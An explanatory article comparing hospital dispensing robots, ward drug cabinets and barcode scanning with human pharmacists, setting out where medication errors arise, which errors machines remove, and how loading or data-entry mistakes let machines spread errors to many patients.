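# Dispensing machines and human pharmacists: comparing the errors each makes and catches

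## How a hospital medicine is ordered, checked and supplied

A hospital pharmacy turns doctors' prescriptions into labelled medicines for particular patients. Traditionally, pharmacy staff read the prescription, took the medicine from a shelf, counted and labelled it by hand, and checked the result. Many hospitals now give part of this work to machines, such as robots that pick packs from storage, computer-controlled drug cupboards on the wards and barcode scanners. These machines pick and count more reliably than people do, but they supply exactly what the doctor ordered, even when the order is wrong. Comparing them with pharmacists therefore starts with the steps between doctor and patient, because each step introduces some mistakes and stops others.

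An order error is a mistake in the prescription itself, such as a wrong dose. A filling error is a mismatch between what the doctor ordered and what the pharmacy picked, counted, packed or labelled. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, recorded examples of both at two Boston hospitals. One doctor ordered 1 g of the sedative lorazepam instead of 1 mg, a thousand times the intended dose. In another case, the pharmacy dispensed the wrong antibiotic, ceftriaxone instead of clindamycin. Comparing the product with the prescription can reveal the wrong antibiotic but not the lorazepam error, because the product would match the order.

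### The order and the clinical review

PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, divides the process into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administering. The lorazepam order can illustrate all four steps.

To order a medicine, a doctor considers the patient and the chart, then specifies a drug, a dose, how often to give it and for how long. Leape and colleagues traced 47 of the 130 ordering errors they found to doctors who did not know enough about the drug, and 31 to doctors who lacked a fact about the patient, such as that the patient's kidneys were failing. Another 14 were slips and memory lapses, including the order for a gram of lorazepam.

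In a hospital that works on paper, a clerk then copies the order onto the sheet that the nurses use. The clerk can introduce errors in copying but rarely catches those already in the order, since clerks usually have no medical training and no reason to question a dose. Electronic prescribing removes most of this step. Beard and Smith (2013), in *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, describe a 1,000-bed NHS hospital where the doctor's entry on the computer also becomes the label on the medicine. This prevents retyping errors, but if the doctor enters a wrong dose, it is printed on the label too.

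In the next step, clinical review, a pharmacist judges whether the order suits the patient before the medicine is supplied. The pharmacist works from the order and whatever the hospital's records show about the patient, and either approves the order or calls the doctor. The pharmacist should catch dangerous drug combinations, known allergies and unsuitable doses. For example, the safe dose of the blood thinner heparin depends on body weight, so a pharmacist who checks the ordered dose against the patient's weight can stop an overdose before it leaves the pharmacy. Clinical review is also meant to stop the gram of lorazepam.

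The pharmacist's check of an order depends heavily on information. At the Boston hospitals, pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details they needed to intercept an improper order. At one of the two hospitals, they had to look for allergies by eye on a computer screen, and they knew only of the allergies that someone had written on the orders.

### Picking, labelling and the accuracy check

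Once the pharmacist has approved the order as right for the patient, the remaining task is to supply what the doctor ordered. James, Barlow and colleagues (2009), in *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors*, reviewed 60 research papers and described the usual sequence. Staff print a label, select the stock, put the right number of tablets or other units in a container and attach the label. Filling errors arise during these steps, most often as the wrong drug, strength, form or quantity, or as wrong directions on the label. Drugs with similar names or packaging are easier to mix up, and studies that measured working conditions found more errors with high workload, interruptions and poor lighting.

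Somebody then carries out an accuracy check to confirm that the prepared product matches the order. Skills for Health's *Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products* (2016), a British occupational standard, makes this a separate step after the clinical check. The person doing it must confirm that a clinical check has taken place, but does not have to repeat it. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* likewise treats a check as comparing an outcome with an instruction, and leaves clinical safety to separate guidance. It also warns that a second checker can create a false sense of security, because each person may assume that the other will catch the mistake.

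In a traditional pharmacy, the same pharmacist often checked that the prescription was safe and released the medicine. PSNet's outline of the dispensing step still assigns both jobs to "the pharmacist", who looks for interactions and allergies and then releases the right quantity in the right form. Beard and Smith point out that the prescription and the medicine used to stay in view together until someone bagged them for the ward. The pharmacist making the final check was only supposed to match the medicine to the prescription, but could still reconsider the dose of a drug such as lorazepam.

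Not every pharmacy worked like this. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, describes one where the pharmacist who first screened a prescription did not do the final check. There is a case for splitting the jobs, because a second person is less likely to repeat the first person's oversight. But if the second person checks only for accuracy, the split helps catch filling errors and does little to catch order errors.

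Handling the medicine gave staff one more chance to notice an absurd dose, although nobody planned it as a safeguard. The lorazepam order would take a thousand 1 mg tablets for a single dose. A technician counting them out would probably stop and ask, whatever was on the label. In the San Francisco overdose, a robot packed the 38 tablets, so nobody had to count them. Handling helps only when a dose looks strange, and two tablets instead of one do not look strange, nor does one tablet of double the proper strength. Its effect is also hard to measure, since James and colleagues' account of dispensing does not include it as a step.

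### Delivery and the bedside

After the check, the medicine has to reach the right ward and the right drawer on time. In the Boston hospitals, technicians carried medicines to a central bin on each floor, and the steps after that varied by unit and time of day. Of the 38 errors that Leape and colleagues placed at the dispensing stage, 17 were missed doses or doses at the wrong time, and 11 were cases of the wrong drug. So a good part of what researchers call dispensing error is about whether and when a medicine arrived, which no accuracy check at the pharmacy counter would reveal.

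At the bedside, the nurse matches the medicine to the medication record and the patient. Nurses learn this step as the "five rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, time and route. PSNet's *The Pharmacist's Role in Medication Safety* (2019) adds that what is right depends on the patient's age, illness and allergies. A nurse can follow the record exactly and still give a dangerous overdose, such as a gram of lorazepam, if the record is wrong.

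In practice nurses did more than follow the record; they also caught ordering errors. Of the 130 ordering errors in Boston, staff found and corrected 63 before they reached the patient. Nurses caught 55 of these and pharmacists eight. The investigators gathered reports on the wards every day, so they may have missed some corrections that pharmacists made elsewhere, but the nurses' share is too large for that to explain all of it.

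The nurse is also the last check before the patient gets the medicine, and new errors start at this stage too, for instance when someone sets an infusion pump wrongly. Staff intercepted only two of the 126 administration errors. After the dose, staff have to watch its effects and adjust the treatment, which later researchers count as a separate stage called monitoring.

### Which human step each machine replaces

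A dispensing robot, usually in the pharmacy, stores medicines and picks or packs them from electronic orders. If it handles manufacturers' packs, the labelling software signals it to find the pack by barcode and send it down a conveyor or chute, sometimes with the label already attached. The robot replaces the person who fetched the pack and, if it has a labeller, the person who attached the label. At Beard and Smith's hospital, a pharmacist still does a clinical review of each order before the robot acts, but managers decided that the two dispensing checks used previously were no longer necessary. Pharmacists also stopped controlling the whole process, and ward staff now trigger about 60% of dispensing.

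An automated dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled drug cupboard on a ward from which nurses take medicines. James and colleagues call it an electronic storage device because it performs none of the usual dispensing steps. With a cabinet, the pharmacy no longer prepares and delivers each dose for a named patient, and the nurse picks the medicine instead. Nurses can also take some medicines before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, which is one meaning of "override".

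In automated dose dispensing, a machine packs all the medicines a patient takes at one time into one labelled bag, replacing the person who counted and sorted the tablets.

Barcode scanning replaces visual inspection in an accuracy check. A scanner in the pharmacy compares the code on the product with the order, and one at the bedside can do the same just before the nurse gives the dose. Scanning protects well against ceftriaxone being supplied in place of clindamycin, but it gives no protection against the lorazepam order unless the hospital adds software that checks the dose.

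Which machine matters most depends on the country. Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings*, found that 86.1% of US hospitals distributed regular doses mainly from cabinets in 2023, and that 73.6% scanned codes to verify doses in the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* adds that nearly 12% relied mainly on doses that staff prepared by hand in a central pharmacy, and 2% mainly on a central robot. Only about a fifth of the pharmacy directors in the survey replied, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between cabinets and robots is too large to be an accident. In a typical American hospital, nurses now pick doses from a cabinet, a job that pharmacy staff used to do.

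Schneider and colleagues also found that 73.4% of hospitals used autoverification, in which software approves certain orders without waiting for a pharmacist. Unlike the other machines, this software takes over part of clinical review.

### Where preventable injuries begin

The classic figures come from *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen, Laird and colleagues, 1995), which followed the same Boston patients through 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units over six months. Nurse investigators read every chart daily and collected reports from nurses and pharmacists, and two reviewers independently judged each incident. The researchers found 247 injuries from medicines and judged 28% of them preventable. Of the errors behind the preventable injuries, 56% occurred at ordering, 34% at administration, 6% at transcription and 4% at dispensing.

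If a machine had removed every dispensing error in those units and changed nothing else, roughly 96% of the errors that led to preventable injury would have remained. Leape and colleagues, who allowed for several errors behind one injury, attributed a similar share to dispensing, four of 87 errors. Even those four may not all have been filling errors. When a patient received an overdose that a doctor had ordered, the investigators counted an error against the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, because each had a chance to prevent it. Dispensing made up a larger share of all errors, 38 of 334 (11%), but most of those 38 did no harm.

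The data are from 1993, when most of the faulty orders were handwritten. More recent estimates come from Hodkinson, Tyler and colleagues (2020), who combined 81 studies in *Preventable medication harm across health care settings*, and from Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues (2024), who extended that work to 100 studies for the World Health Organization in *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*.

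| Stage | Bates and colleagues | Hodkinson and colleagues | Panagioti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 56% | 58% | 53% |
| Transcription | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Dispensing | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Administration | 34% | 21% | 22% |
| Monitoring | not a separate stage | 47% | 36% |

The newer columns add up to more than 100% because the reviewers pooled each stage separately, from different sets of studies. These columns are also weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the studies in the later review were already in the earlier one, and many date from the 2000s. The dispensing figure in each review is based on only six studies, and its plausible range in the later review is about 2% to 9%. None of these figures describes a present-day hospital that relies heavily on robots and scanners. Still, in all three analyses, ordering was the largest source of preventable harm, and dispensing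 was the smallest or close to it.

The low dispensing figure includes only the harm that got past people who were already checking, so it does not show that filling is easy or that the checks are unnecessary. James and colleagues cite an estimate that community pharmacists in England and Wales catch 85% of dispensing errors before the patient receives the medicine. To improve on human checking, a machine that replaces these people has to catch as many errors as they do and some that they miss.

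The ceiling also limits only the injuries a machine can prevent, not those that installing it can add. Suppose a hospital has 100 preventable drug injuries, divided among the stages as in Boston, and installs a machine that fills every order perfectly. The machine prevents four injuries, but if the staff it displaced had been stopping some bad orders, and injuries from ordering rise from 56 to 60 without them, the total is still 100.

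## How dispensing machines work and which errors they remove

Dispensing machines prevent many filling errors because they identify a medicine by its code rather than its name or appearance, and they either check the count or make counting unnecessary. Hospitals use several designs, and each leaves different steps to staff.

### From electronic order to labelled product

A pack-picking robot handles manufacturers' boxes. *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia* (Momattin, Arafa and colleagues, 2021) describes a private outpatient pharmacy with two of these robots, each holding up to 12,500 packs. A loader takes in each new pack and reads its barcode and expiry date, and the software assigns it a space. When a prescription arrives from the hospital's computer, the robot collects the packs with the matching code, up to eight in one trip, and sends them to the dispensing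 desks.

Matching drugs by code prevents look-alike and wrong-strength errors. Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, give typical examples of human mix-ups from Japan, including dispensing Norvasc, a blood-pressure drug, instead of Nolvadex, a breast-cancer drug, and a 2.5 mg tablet of the heart drug bisoprolol instead of a 0.625 mg tablet, a fourfold overdose. The two strengths of bisoprolol may sit side by side on a shelf in similar boxes, but their codes differ, so a scanner is no more likely to confuse them than any other two products.

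A pack-picking robot avoids miscounting because it doesn't count tablets, but this works only if the pharmacy supplies whole packs. *Evaluating the Impact of Drug Dispensing Systems on the Safety and Efficiency* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes two machines at Singapore General Hospital that could pick only complete boxes, strips or blister packs, so the pharmacy rounded quantities up. It later stopped rounding up furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, because doctors often prescribed short courses and patients could end up with too much of it.

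The Singapore machines also labelled the bags. Staff loaded each medicine into a cartridge with its own barcode, and a robotic arm scanned the cartridge before picking from it. The arm picked a pack only if the code matched. It lifted the pack by suction and put it in a resealable bag, on which the machine printed the patient's details and the dosing instructions. If staff had loaded the cartridge correctly, nobody could take the wrong strength or put the right medicine in another patient's bag.

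A unit-dose robot handles single doses instead of boxes. Cousein, Mareville and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*, studied one in Valenciennes, in northern France. The robot seals each tablet, capsule or half-tablet in its own small bag and prints the drug, dose, batch and expiry date on it. When an order arrives, it gathers the patient's bags for the day, sorts them by time and attaches them to a ring labelled with the patient's name, ward and bed.

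Because each bag holds one dose, nobody counts tablets, and the name of the drug stays with the tablet until the nurse opens the bag. Previously, nurses in Valenciennes prepared doses from a large stock on the ward, and most tablets were out of their original packaging by the time they reached the patient.

If the bag also has a barcode, the nurse can scan it at the bedside. Croce, De Nardo and colleagues (2026) call the combination of electronic prescribing, automated dispensing and bedside scanning a closed loop. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, tested such a system on six wards in Rotterdam.

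With guided picking, a person still picks the medicine, but the equipment makes it harder to pick the wrong one. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a counter of locked drawers at a 2,202-bed hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. When a pharmacist scans the code on a medicine's label, a light comes on at the right drawer and only that drawer unlocks, then locks again when it is shut. This stops the pharmacist from opening a neighbouring drawer, but they still have to take out the right quantity.

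The main robot in Kobe brings the right storage bin to an opening, and a person takes out the quantity shown on a screen. A camera or a built-in scale then checks the quantity. A second robot weighs and packs powdered medicines. For products that fit neither machine, staff use a handheld scanner to confirm that they have the right drug, and they count the quantity themselves.

Newer robots rely on the same principle. Omnicell says its XR2, a robot for central pharmacies, scans every medicine as it enters and leaves. In *Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet*, Lin, Gamble and colleagues (2024) followed a large American hospital that replaced an older robot with an XR2.

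### Error rates before and after

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that counted errors before and after they installed a machine.

| Hospital | What researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe, Takase and colleagues | Errors that pharmacists caught before supply | 0.204% (324 of 158,548 orders) | 0.044% (50 of 114,111) |
| Kobe | Errors that others found after supply | 0.015% (24) | 0.002% (2) |
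| Madrid | Errors that observers saw in an outpatient pharmacy | 1.31% (43 of 3,284 prescriptions) | 0.63% (19 of 3,004) |
| Taichung, Yu and colleagues | Errors that staff reported | 0.0063% (968 of 15.4 million orders) | 0.0014% (773 of 56.3 million) |
| Saudi Arabia, Momattin and colleagues | Errors that staff reported or discovered, per 1,000 items | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| United States, Lin and colleagues | Errors that staff caught before supply | 0.5% | 0.41% |
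| Valenciennes, Cousein and colleagues | Wrong, mistimed or missed doses that observers saw on the ward | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Rotterdam, Jessurun and colleagues | Doses with an error that observers saw on the wards | 19.5% (291 of 1,490) | 15.8% (258 of 1,630) |

The rows are not comparable. The Taichung figures include only reported errors, whereas observers in Madrid, Valenciennes and Rotterdam watched the work and saw far more errors. The last two rows also include nurses' bedside mistakes.

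The error rate fell within each hospital, but by very different amounts. The most dramatic result came from Saudi Arabia, where a study reported that errors settled at zero while the pharmacy's monthly workload rose by more than half. This result needs the most caution because employees of the company that makes the robot co-wrote the study.

*Automated dispensing systems* (Lehnbom, Oliver and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 28 studies of hospital dispensing machines. Robots in UK pharmacies cut dispensing errors from 0.64% to 0.28% in one study, and from 1.2% to 0.6% at one of the sites in another. But some studies in the review found reductions small enough to be due to chance, and one found no reduction.

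The fall in errors caught by pharmacists in the Kobe figures is unlikely to mean that they had stopped looking carefully. The errors that nurses, other staff and patients found later also fell, from 24 to two, and that number should have risen if pharmacists had been missing more.

### Which errors went away

The Kobe researchers also sorted the errors by type. These are the ones that pharmacists caught before the medicine left the pharmacy:

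| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 170 (0.107%) | 32 (0.028%) |
| Wrong strength | 83 (0.052%) | 0 |
| Wrong drug | 39 (0.025%) | 1 (0.001%) |
| Wrong form, such as a tablet for a suppository | 16 (0.010%) | 0 |
| Others | 16 (0.010%) | 17 (0.015%) |

Wrong-strength and wrong-drug errors almost disappeared, as one would expect if checking codes had replaced reading labels. These are also the errors most likely to hurt someone. An extra strip of the right tablets is usually a nuisance, but a tablet four times the intended strength can endanger a patient.

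Wrong-quantity errors fell by about three-quarters and then stopped falling. Most of the remaining errors occurred with the handheld scanner, although staff used it for only 8.7% of orders. Unlike the scanner, the robot checks the count with a camera or a scale. The difference between the two devices is better evidence than the overall fall that the robot caused the improvement, because both were in use in the same pharmacy during the same months.

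Errors in the "others" category rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance, and their share of the caught errors went from 5% to 34%. Both errors that got out of the pharmacy after the change were also in this category. Takase and colleagues give the example of someone putting medicines into a paper bag with the wrong label. The robot had verified the drug and the quantity, but a person did the bagging afterwards. If the label is another patient's, the patient can get the wrong treatment even if every tablet in the bag is correct.

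In 2013, a pharmacy in Singapore used both machines and staff to pick medicines, so their errors can be compared over the same period. In the median month, staff picking by hand made 2.73 errors per 1,000 medicines, while the machines made none. The machines never picked the wrong drug or strength that year, but they sometimes picked the wrong quantity when the packaging was warped or perforated. Ong and colleagues relied on dispensing staff to record errors, so the true rates were probably higher. The machines also handled easier items, since staff had to pick all the loose tablets, liquids, vials and suppositories.

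In Taichung, reports of the wrong drug fell by 81% per order, but wrong-strength errors did not fall significantly. Staff reported 12 wrong-strength errors before the changes and 35 in the last period, when the hospital dispensed nearly four times as many orders. This seems to contradict the Kobe results, but the difference may be partly due to how errors were categorized. Taichung had a separate, far larger "wrong dose" category, which fell by 82%, and some mix-ups between strengths may have been recorded under it.

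The severity ratings in Taichung are a bigger reason for caution, because between 97% and 98.8% of the reported "errors" fell into the lowest category, which covers circumstances that could lead to an error. Only 29 reports before the changes, and 13 in the final period, described an actual error. Nobody recorded any harm in either period, so the study cannot show that the machines prevented injuries.

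Results from the wards differ again because errors there also include doses that never arrive. Observers in Valenciennes saw 18 wrong drugs before the robot was introduced and one afterwards, and wrong doses fell from 15 to four. Missed doses barely changed, from 34 to 32, although the observers watched more doses in the second period, and they made up most of the 41 errors seen in that period.

Cousein and colleagues attribute some of the missed doses to the robot's schedule. It ran five days a week and prepared the day's medicines in advance, so medicines ordered later were not on the ring. Nurses were supposed to get these from a dispensing cabinet or call the pharmacy, but did not always do so. Other doses were missed when a doctor ordered a drug that the hospital did not stock and the pharmacist waited for the doctor to approve a substitute. A few may not have been mistakes, because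 doses that a nurse sensibly held back without written permission were also counted as missed.

In Rotterdam, missed doses fell from 4.6% to 2.0% and wrong doses from 3.8% to 2.1%. More importantly, errors that researchers judged capable of causing harm fell from 44 before the change to five afterwards, or from 3.0% to 0.3% of doses, while total errors fell by only about a fifth.

It is unclear which part of the Rotterdam system reduced errors. Nurses scanned the patient's barcode for only 13.6% of doses and the medicine's for 55.9%, and the scanning software did not check the number of tablets, which limited the errors that bedside scanning could prevent. The bags from the robot probably account for much of the reduction, and the smaller stock of loose medicines on the wards may also have helped.

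### Medicines that do not fit the machine

None of the hospitals used its robot for every medicine. In Kobe, 623 of the 749 approved oral and topical medicines could go in the main machine. The rest needed refrigeration, came in large packs or, like opioid painkillers, were under strict legal control. *A centralized automated-dispensing system in a French teaching hospital* gives similar reasons for excluding medicines, and adds excessive weight and boxes without a barcode. The Singapore machines handled only 21% of picks.

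Medicines that staff still pick by hand can account for most of the errors that remain after a robot is installed. In Madrid, observers recorded 19 errors with the robot in use, but only three were in the 2,496 prescriptions that involved no hand-picking, a rate of 0.12%. The other 16 therefore came from about 508 prescriptions that included hand-picked medicines. That is a rate of roughly 3%, more than double the whole pharmacy's rate before the robot arrived.

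The American figures suggest something similar. The XR2 handled nearly 71% of the workload and made no dispensing errors, yet the overall error rate fell only from 0.5% to 0.41%. If both figures cover the same orders, the remaining 29% had an error rate of about 1.4%.

There are two plausible explanations. The leftover products may always have been the hardest to pick correctly, with their higher error rate hidden in the old average. Or people may make more mistakes when they handle only the awkward items and have to switch between two ways of working. The before-and-after figures cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a hospital should not expect the pharmacy's error rate to fall to the robot's own rate. The drugs that people still pick may also include some of the most dangerous, such as opioids.

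### What the study designs leave uncertain

None of the hospitals in the table assigned orders or wards to the machine at random. A before-and-after study cannot separate the machine's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods. In Kobe, the patients and staff changed, and the "before" months, March to August 2020, were also the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Takase and colleagues themselves call for an interrupted time series, which would follow the error rate for long enough to show whether it was already falling before the machine was introduced.

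Hospitals also tend to make several changes over the same period. Taichung added ward cabinets in December 2017, bedside barcodes in July 2018 and the locking drawers in November 2020. The error rate fell after the cabinets, barely changed after the barcodes and fell again after the drawers. Staff training and other changes also accumulated over six years.

The Valenciennes result is the hardest to attribute to a single cause. Before the change, doctors wrote orders on paper, and nurses copied them out and picked the medicines from a ward cupboard. Afterwards, the hospital had electronic ordering, a unit-dose robot, a dispensing cabinet and a pharmacist who checked every order. The 53% fall in errors is the combined effect of all these changes. It also provides little evidence about how pharmacists compare with machines, because the robot replaced nurses.

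How much a robot reduces errors also depends on what the pharmacy used before. Technicians in Madrid were already using barcodes to check their picking, so the fall in errors there measures what a robot adds to scanning. A pharmacy that still relied on reading labels might gain more. In the American hospital, the new robot replaced an old one, which may help explain why the overall improvement was so small.

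Comparisons between hospitals avoid the problem of dates, but the hospitals can differ in more than their dispensing systems. Lehnbom and colleagues describe a study in which a German hospital using machine-packed doses had a 2.4% error rate, compared with 5.1% in a German hospital with traditional ward stock and 8.0% in a British one. A pharmacist visited the German hospital with the machine twice a day, but visited the traditional one only twice a year. In another study in the same review, an American ward with a unit-dose system had a 6.9% error rate, compared with 3.0% on a British ward that used ward stock and had several pharmacist visits a day. The pharmacists' visits may therefore have affected error rates as much as the packaging did.

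Studies with a control group are rare. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on dispensing cabinets, lists two Danish ones by Risør and colleagues. In one, on haematology wards, a combination of cabinet, electronic records and bedside scanning reduced administration errors. The other, on acute wards, compared ordinary practice with two automated systems that both included unit-dose packing and scanning. A control group makes it more credible that the whole combination worked, but it does not show how much the machine that fills the order contributed.

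*Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings* (Shbaily, Dighriri and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 studies into one effect size of 0.505, which it calls moderately positive. Some of these studies evaluated robots that mix chemotherapy, electronic prescribing systems, or schemes for sharing vials of expensive drugs. Because the effect size averages error rates, working time and money saved, it has no clear meaning for someone deciding whether a robot will pick the right tablets.

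### Who still checked the output

In Kobe, a second pharmacist compared the prepared medicines with the prescription both before and after the robots arrived. The study therefore compares machine picking with pharmacist picking when a pharmacist checks the result in both cases. It does not show what would happen without that check.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how the robots would perform without a pharmacist's check. After the change, people found 52 errors in 114,111 orders, 50 of which the check had stopped. Without it, all 52 would have left the pharmacy, a rate of 0.046%. The rate for hand-picking without a check would have been about 0.22%, so the machines picked more accurately than the people they replaced. But hand-picking with a check had a rate of only 0.015%. On these figures, a hospital that bought the robots and dropped the check would have sent out three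 times as many filling errors as before.

This is only an estimate. It leaves out errors nobody noticed and includes mistakes with medicines staff still filled by hand. Staff might also take more care if they knew nobody would check their work. To measure what the check adds, the hospital would have to drop it for some orders, keep it for others and compare the results.

Most of the other hospitals kept people in similar positions. In Singapore, a pharmacist reviewed every prescription clinically, and a pharmacist or technician checked accuracy before handing over the medicine. In Valenciennes, technicians checked the rings that the robot had assembled. In Taichung, the locking drawers guided pharmacists but did not replace them. The American study measured errors that staff prevented, so staff there must still have been checking for them.

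These studies also did not test whether machines could replace clinical review. They counted an error when the product or dose differed from the order, so a robot that accurately filled an order for a gram of lorazepam, a dangerous overdose, would have counted as correct. The hospital in Valenciennes expanded pharmacists' review with the new system, from only orders for medicines not available on the ward to all orders, every day.

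The closest thing to a test of substitution comes from an English hospital where managers dropped both dispensing checks after linking electronic prescribing to the robots. Beard and Smith report no dispensing errors among the products that the linked system supplied, and no increase in the pharmacy's overall error rate. The result is encouraging for replacing the accuracy check, at least for packs that a robot can handle, but it comes from one hospital, and one of the two authors worked in its pharmacy department. Without a check in the pharmacy, an error can be counted only if someone on the ward or a patient notices it. The hospital also kept its pharmacists' clinical review, so it did not test what happens when a machine fills an order that no pharmacist has read.

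## Errors that dispensing machines introduce or spread

Dispensing machines prevent many of the mistakes that people make when picking medicines from a shelf, but they rely on people to load them and on other computers to send the right order. Ward cabinets also rely on nurses to choose the right item from a screen. A mistake at any of these points can reach the patient even if the machine works as intended, and sometimes the machine itself fails. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports, which show how these failures happen but not how often.

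### Loading the wrong medicine

A robot that packs loose tablets keeps each medicine in its own container, called a cell, cassette or canister. The barcode is on the manufacturer's bottle, not on the tablets. Once someone has emptied a bottle into a cell, the robot identifies the tablets only by the cell they are in, so correct identification depends on the barcode scan at loading.

Pharmacy Times' *Ensure the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Technology* (2022) describes how a wrong bottle can get past the barcode scan when a machine is refilled. An employee was refilling a cell with 50 mg tablets of trazodone, an antidepressant, and took two 500-tablet bottles from the shelf. The second bottle held 50 mg tablets of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. The same company made both, the bottles looked nearly identical, and one stood right behind the other. The software required a barcode scan, but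 not of every bottle, so anyone adding 1,000 tablets could scan one bottle and pour in two.

A pharmacist caught the mistake before any patient received the wrong drug. While checking a trazodone prescription, she noticed that the container seemed to hold two different drugs, although both tablets were round, white and about the same size. The mixture probably helped her. If the cell had held only topiramate, the tablets would have all looked the same, and she would have had to notice that they were all wrong. The pharmacy now allows staff to use only one bottle at a time when they refill the robot.

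The software in most of these machines requires a scan of only one bottle per refill, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors. ISMP's *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology* describes another pharmacy, where someone added several bottles of the antidepressant paroxetine to the cell for promethazine, an allergy and nausea drug. The pharmacy had recently squeezed its shelves together while installing more technology, and the two drugs had probably become mixed up behind the front row. Staff discovered the mistake about a month later and contacted every patient who might have received the wrong tablets.

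Staff can also skip the scan. Canadian Healthcare Network's *Missing medication, dosing errors and more* (2024) reports on 185 incidents, analysed by ISMP Canada, involving central fill pharmacies, which prepare prescriptions in bulk for other pharmacies. In one, an employee refilled a canister meant for 15 mg tablets of the blood thinner rivaroxaban with 20 mg tablets, without scanning the bottle. The pharmacy packed the stronger tablets into orders for three weeks before anyone noticed. Each tablet contained a third more of the drug than intended, and too much of a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding.

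Loading mistakes affect ward cabinets too. *Right Place, Right Drug, Wrong Strength* (Jelincic and Greenall, 2018) describes a two-year-old girl in a hospital burns unit who received the opioid oxycodone for painful dressing changes. A pharmacist working a casual shift had put a concentrated solution in the cabinet where the weaker children's solution belonged. The nurse did not compare the concentration with the order, and the child received almost five times the intended dose. She had three doses in less than eight hours. Her mother noticed that her breathing was shallow, and a doctor who was preparing to put her on a ventilator checked the day's medicines and found the cause. She recovered after several doses of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids.

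Jelincic and Greenall point out that people tend to see what they expect in a familiar place, especially a locked cabinet, and may not look at all. A bedside scan could have caught the wrong solution if the bottle had its own barcode, but the nurse would still have had to act on the warning. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, describes a Pennsylvania case in which the pharmacy stocked a cabinet with fast-acting oxycodone instead of slow-release morphine of the same strength. The bedside scanner identified the wrong product, but the nurse dismissed the warning.

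Bedside scanning gives less protection when a machine has repacked loose tablets. The machine prints each bag's barcode from its record of which drug each storage cell holds. If someone has poured topiramate into the trazodone cell, the machine prints a trazodone barcode on a bag of topiramate, and the bedside scanner accepts it.

### How one mistake reaches many patients

When a pharmacist picks the wrong bottle by hand, usually only one patient gets the wrong medicine, because the next prescription requires a new pick, which will probably be right. But when someone loads the wrong medicine into a dispensing machine's cell, every prescription filled from it will be wrong until the cell runs out or somebody notices.

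If each prescription is for 30 tablets, a 500-tablet bottle of the wrong drug loaded into an empty cell would fill 16 prescriptions. If an employee mixed it with 500 of the right tablets, as in the trazodone case, the wrong drug could end up in as many as 33 prescriptions, some with only a few wrong tablets. A central pharmacy that refills the same canister for weeks could affect many more people.

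Mistakes can also spread in a pharmacy without robots. Someone who puts a box of the wrong tablets on a shelf, or in an ordinary ward cupboard, may cause a series of errors. But each person who takes a pack has another chance to read its label. Loose tablets in a robot have no label to check, because whoever loaded the cell threw it away.

Repetition gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but the rivaroxaban mistake still lasted three weeks and the paroxetine mistake about a month. Once someone notices, the pharmacy can work out which patients may have received tablets from that cell, as the pharmacy with the paroxetine did. A single wrong pick by hand can't be traced this way. The result of a comparison with hand-picking can depend on whether researchers count such an episode as one error or as one for every patient.

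### Orders that go wrong before they reach the machine

Automated dose dispensing needs more data than a pack-picking robot does, because the machine sorts each patient's tablets into bags by time of day. In the Netherlands, a pharmacy enters the prescription into its own computer. Staff then use a separate part of the software to set how many tablets the patient takes and when. Many pharmacies send this file to an outside supplier, whose robot packs a roll of bags to last a week or two.

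In *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, Cheung, van den Bemt and colleagues (2014) searched 15,113 reports that Dutch health workers had made to a national register between January 2012 and February 2013, and found 268 that involved automated dose dispensing. Two pharmacists then worked out where each incident began.

| Where the incident began | Community pharmacies (227) | Hospitals (41) |
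|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 4 (2%) | 3 (7%) |
| Entering the prescription and sending it to the supplier | 99 (43.6%) | 10 (24%) |
| Filling the bags | 43 (18.9%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Changing filled bags by hand | 19 (8.4%) | 0 |
| Handing out the bags | 23 (10.1%) | 1 (2%) |
| Giving or taking the medicine | 4 (2%) | 4 (10%) |
| Unknown | 35 (15.4%) | 12 (29.3%) |

In community pharmacies, more than twice as many incidents began with entering the prescription as with filling the bags. Cheung and colleagues cite a six-month study in which the packing machines made only 70 to 100 errors per million. A service that uses an extremely accurate machine can therefore still make many errors.

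These figures do not show how much riskier data entry is than machine packing. The 43.6% is a share of reported incidents, whereas the machine figure is an error rate, and nobody recorded how many prescriptions the pharmacies had entered. Reporting was voluntary, so the register missed many incidents and may over-represent the more striking ones. The two pharmacists initially agreed on where an incident began in only 44.1% of community cases and 29.3% of hospital cases, although they later settled their differences. In the hospital reports, filling the bags accounted for slightly more incidents than data entry, but there were too few reports to conclude much from the difference.

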